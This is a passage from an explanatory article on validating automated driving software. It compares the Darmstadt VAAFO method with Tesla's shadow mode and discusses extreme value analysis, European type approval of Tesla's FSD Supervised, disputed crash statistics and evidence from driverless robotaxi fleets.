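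Wachenfeld describes a similar difficulty with test drivers who intervene to avert danger. Nobody knows how severe the accident would have been, so it cannot be compared with a human benchmark. Such interventions can only be used to compare automated vehicles with each other. The same applies to virtual collisions, because their severity depends on reactions that never took place, as the braking example shows. Virtual collisions could still help a manufacturer judge whether a new version of its software is better than the last, if both versions run on the same roads and frozen traffic distorts their results in a similar way.

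Near misses might support a stronger conclusion through extreme value analysis, which fits a statistical distribution to the most dangerous moments in a set of drives and extrapolates to the probability of a collision. Betschinske and colleagues report that Åsljung, Nilsson and Fredriksson applied this method to ordinary driving data. It needed far less driving than a test that counts collisions, and its results agreed with accident statistics, but the estimates depended heavily on the chosen measure of danger. VAAFO could supply such a measure for every virtual vehicle. However, the extrapolation depends most on the extreme values, and these may well come from the least reliable cases, like the braking example, in which the recorded traffic does not react to the virtual vehicle.

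Betschinske and colleagues assess ten approaches to reducing road tests, including replayed drives, extreme value analysis and scenario-based testing, though they do not discuss VAAFO. They find that all ten have substantial shortcomings or lack something needed for practical use, and that none can fully replace road tests. They consider it particularly important to develop methods that study the precursors of dangerous behaviour, partly because such methods also reveal how a system works internally.

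Wachenfeld considers distance driven in real use representative "without question", because the released cars are doing the same driving that the proof is meant to cover. Strictly, though, a proof based on that distance covers only the past. Because traffic changes, Wachenfeld recommends continuing to count accidents after an automated car has passed the test.

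## How VAAFO differs from shadow mode

Carmakers also run driving software in cars without letting it control them, which the industry calls shadow mode. Tesla defined the term in a letter to California's vehicle regulator, which Automotive Testing Technology International printed. The letter says that features in shadow mode "run in the background without actuating vehicle controls" and provide data on how they would perform in real conditions.

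VAAFO fits that definition, but it differs in what happens to the software's decisions and in why engineers want the data.

### What Tesla announced

An early version of shadow mode dealt with false alarms from radar. When a road rises towards an overhead sign, the sign can appear on radar as an obstacle in the car's path, and by the time the slope changes it is too late to brake. According to CleanTechnica's *Tesla Autopilot Upgrade Will Make Radar A Primary Control Sensor* (2016), Tesla's cars would at first only note where such objects were, compare when the software would have braked with what the driver did, and upload the result. If several cars drove safely past an object, Tesla would add it to a list of harmless ones. The software would start braking mildly once the data showed that false alarms would be rare.

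A month later, in October 2016, Tesla announced that all its new cars would have the hardware for full self-driving. Chapman (2016) reported that the software would first run in shadow mode and record when it could have prevented or caused an accident. Tesla wanted to learn whether the software was safer than a person, which is close to the question behind VAAFO.

By 2019 Tesla was describing a different use of shadow mode. At an investor event that April, Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, explained how engineers find inaccuracies in the neural network's output and use them to train it. According to CleanTechnica's *Tesla Autonomy Day* (2019), the next step was to have the system identify such inaccuracies itself, and then to run it in shadow mode. The newsletter Dynamically Typed described the loop as it stood in 2021. Tesla put a new model into the cars in "ghost mode", watched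 its predictions and adjusted the 221 hand-written triggers that collected new training images. People then labelled the images using radar data and neural networks too slow to run in a car.

### Company practice in 2025 and 2026

Tesla still relies heavily on triggers. Merritt (2025) summarizes a talk in which Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's vice-president of AI, said that the fleet could supply 500 years of driving data every day and that Tesla uses triggers to find the rare cases. Tesla's *Data Provision Disclosure* lists a collision, a software failure and a service request as events that can make a car generate data. Video clips for "fleet learning" are a few megabytes each, and owners have to opt in. Neither account uses the term shadow mode, so it is unclear how many of today's uploads are triggered by a difference between the output of software running passively and the driver's actions.

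The American electric carmaker Rivian has a similar loop. Its chief executive, RJ Scaringe, told Fortune (2025) that a data policy in the cars identifies "important and interesting events". Rivian trains a large driving model on them offline, then distils it into a smaller one that fits in the car. At its autonomy event that December, Rivian described how its cars tag events and then upload them. It did not describe silent software whose decisions the car compares with the driver's, so this may be fleet data collection without a shadow mode.

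BMW's scheme has the same ambiguity. According to 32cars.ru's *BMW's new data collection system for vehicle safety* (2026), the iX3 began recording video and sensor data in Germany in April 2026, with the customer's consent, around sudden braking, emergency manoeuvres and possible collisions. These triggers depend on what happens to the real car, so they should collect many of the near misses that Winner and colleagues call dark matter, but would miss a fault in software that was not driving. If the driver steered calmly around a parked van that the software would have hit, nothing would trigger a recording.

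Telemetry from customers' cars can be used for validation as well as training. GM lists it as one of three data streams for validating its coming eyes-off system, alongside a development fleet and simulation. But much of GM's experience is with software that was driving the car. GM's *Building the driver of the future* reports more than 800 million hands-free miles in nearly 700,000 cars with Super Cruise, its driver-assistance system.

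### The two methods side by side

Tesla has published the most about shadow mode, so the table uses its descriptions.

| | Shadow mode at Tesla | VAAFO |
|---|---|---|
| What runs in the car | Features or neural networks without access to the controls | Driving software, plus a simulated car that obeys it |
| What engineers compare | The software's outputs with the driver's actions | A simulated drive of several seconds with the real one |
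| Who or what decides which was right | The driver's action in the radar scheme, people who label images in the training loop | A measure of danger that applies to both drives |
| What gets saved | Disagreements with the driver, and scenes that match a trigger | Stretches where the drives differ enough or the danger passes a threshold |
| Main purpose | Training data | Finding unknown dangers and supporting release |
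| What is public | General descriptions | The method and small experiments, but no results from a customer fleet |

The second row matters most for judging safety. Suppose the software steers one degree too far to the left at 30 m/s. At any single moment, this hardly counts as a disagreement. Left uncorrected, it moves the car half a metre sideways every second, and a car with 0.9 m to spare on each side leaves its lane in under two seconds. The software might steer back in time or repeat the error. Comparing momentary outputs can't show which, because the human driver keeps the real car in the middle of the lane and the software always gets its next input from there. In VAAFO, the virtual vehicle drifts, and the software has to respond to the drift it caused.

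Tesla has met this problem too. In Merritt's summary, Elluswamy calls evaluation the hardest challenge, because a model can do well offline and then fail on the road. Tesla addresses this with a neural network that generates video for all eight of the car's cameras at once. Engineers can use it to replay an old failure with new software, or to add a pedestrian who was never there. So Tesla does simulate how a drive would continue, but separately from the recording in the car. Its simulator can produce views from places the real car never went, which VAAFO's coordinate transformation cannot do. But engineers then have to trust generated images and behaviour, whereas VAAFO keeps the measurements from the road.

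Some of the Darmstadt work also blurs the line between the methods. Wang and colleagues' silent test of a lane-marking detector was closer to Tesla's checks on its neural networks than to the original VAAFO. Some software also plans a path several seconds ahead. Engineers can compare this whole path with the driver's, which is more informative than comparing one steering angle but still leaves out the corrections the software would make as new data arrived.

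### When the driver is the one at fault

A case in which the driver errs and the software does not separates the two approaches more sharply. Take a car travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) when a pedestrian steps onto a crossing 45 m ahead. (The numbers are illustrative.) The driver is looking at a phone and keeps going. The software brakes at 4 m/s². After three seconds the real car reaches the crossing, and the pedestrian jumps back just in time. The virtual vehicle is 18 m behind by then, and it comes to a stop with

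$$45-\frac{15^2}{2\times 4}\approx 17\ \text{m}$$

to spare.

If the driver's action is the standard, the software braked unnecessarily, because the driver didn't brake and nobody was hurt. Tesla's radar scheme had some protection against this mistake, since it waited for several cars to pass the same object. That works for a road sign, but a pedestrian will be gone when the next car comes. Training the software to imitate this driver would be worse, because it would learn not to brake.

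A person who watched the clip would see at once that the driver was at fault, so shadow mode can lead to the right answer, provided the disagreement triggers an upload and somebody reviews it. A near miss like this one is harder to handle than a collision with the pedestrian, because a collision is itself a reason to save data and leaves little doubt that braking was correct.

VAAFO can judge this case without a reviewer if the sensors detected the pedestrian. The danger measure is high for the real car and low for the virtual one, so the software is rated safer. The pedestrian jumped in reaction to the real car, but this doesn't affect the result because the virtual car stops well before the crossing. A version of VAAFO that saves only dangerous stretches of the virtual drive would save nothing from this encounter, which is acceptable if engineers are looking for faults in the software.

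But doing better than a driver with a phone is an easy standard to meet. On the web page *Verification and validation*, Wang describes work on a stricter one, a computer model of a careful and competent driver. If an automated car collides in a scenario where this model driver does not, the automated car is to blame. At the crossing, the software would pass that test too, but the real driver's carelessness would not count in its favor.

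### Whether one came from the other

VAAFO appeared in 2015, and Tesla announced shadow mode in October 2016. No documented link in either direction has come to light, and the order of the dates is not evidence that Tesla took the idea from Darmstadt. Software engineers have long run a new program beside an old one before switching over, so the two groups could easily have reached the same idea separately. Darmstadt's own later work does have a documented link to VAAFO, since Wang and colleagues placed their 2022 method for customers' cars "within the frame of" it.

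### What counts as evidence for approval

The 2022 edition of ISO 21448 requires manufacturers to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, and largely leaves them to choose and justify their methods. Recordings from VAAFO or shadow mode could support that argument as part of a search for unknown dangers. The UN's 2024 guidelines on automated driving systems, written to prepare for binding rules, combine an audit of the manufacturer's safety case with track tests, road tests and monitoring in service. Passive recordings could go into the safety case, but the road tests and monitoring concern software that is controlling the car.

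On 10 April 2026, the Dutch vehicle authority RDW approved Tesla's most advanced driver-assistance system, FSD Supervised, under UN Regulation 171, as The Next Web's *The Netherlands becomes the first European country to approve Tesla’s FSD Supervised* (2026) reported. The regulation covers systems that a driver has to supervise, so the requirements were lower than for automated driving. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* lists more than 1,000 of the authority's own test runs, over 3,000 hours of testing, and data from 1.8 million km driven in Europe with the system. RDW used recent Teslas without the system only as a benchmark for the test cars that had it. It mentions no data from software running silently.

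The choice of benchmark can greatly change a safety comparison. EVXL's *Tesla Fed Misleading FSD Safety Numbers to European Regulators, Reuters Finds* (2026) reports that Tesla compared its own airbag-deployment crashes with a national rate that included far milder collisions. When Marco Benedetti, a researcher at the University of Michigan, counted only airbag crashes on both sides, Tesla's "10 times safer" claim shrank to about three times the distance between crashes. Even that figure favours Tesla, because its cars were 4.1 years old on average, compared with 12.8 for all American cars. RDW's comparison with other recent Teslas should avoid most of the age problem. A simulation has no airbags, so engineers counting virtual collisions would have to decide which contacts were severe enough to include.

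RDW also monitors the system in use and has increased reporting from yearly to monthly. According to its June 2026 statement, nearly 40,000 cars had driven about 24 million km with no "relevant incidents". By Wachenfeld's rule for a test without accidents, this shows that such incidents are on average more than 8 million km apart, at 5% error. The 24 million km driven is only about a tenth of the average distance between fatal accidents on German roads. The result also reflects the combined performance of the software and its supervising driver.

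Tesla has since published more data, again from active driving. EVwire describes a dashboard from September 2026 with collision rates for about 70,000 European users and for roughly 3 billion km in North America. Ten years earlier, Tesla had expected shadow mode to provide data on whether its software was safer than people.

### What driverless fleets add

Driverless cars provide evidence that neither passive software nor supervised driving can. The software's driving affects which situations arise, other people react to it, and no driver intervenes. The severity of a collision is known, so engineers don't need a factor to convert virtual collisions into real ones.

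These distances are still short by Wachenfeld's standards. GM puts the driverless record of Cruise, its former robotaxi company, at more than 5 million miles, and Basenor's *Tesla AI VP Ashok Elluswamy* reports that Tesla has passed 1 million. Waymo, another robotaxi operator, had reported 127 million driverless miles (204 million km) up to September 2025. That is slightly less than the average distance between two fatal accidents in Germany, and a proof would require driving three times that average without a fatal accident. The comparison is rough because Waymo drives mainly in American cities. Injuries are much more frequent than deaths, so a record of this length can already support a statistical comparison with human drivers' injury rates.

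Driverless cars have also exposed faults that a passive test would probably miss. In October 2023 in San Francisco, another car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her too and stopped. Its software then mistook the collision for a side impact and pulled over towards the kerb, dragging her about six metres. In a VAAFO test, the virtual vehicle would have registered a collision, but its sensors would not have felt a real impact, so the software would have had none to misjudge.
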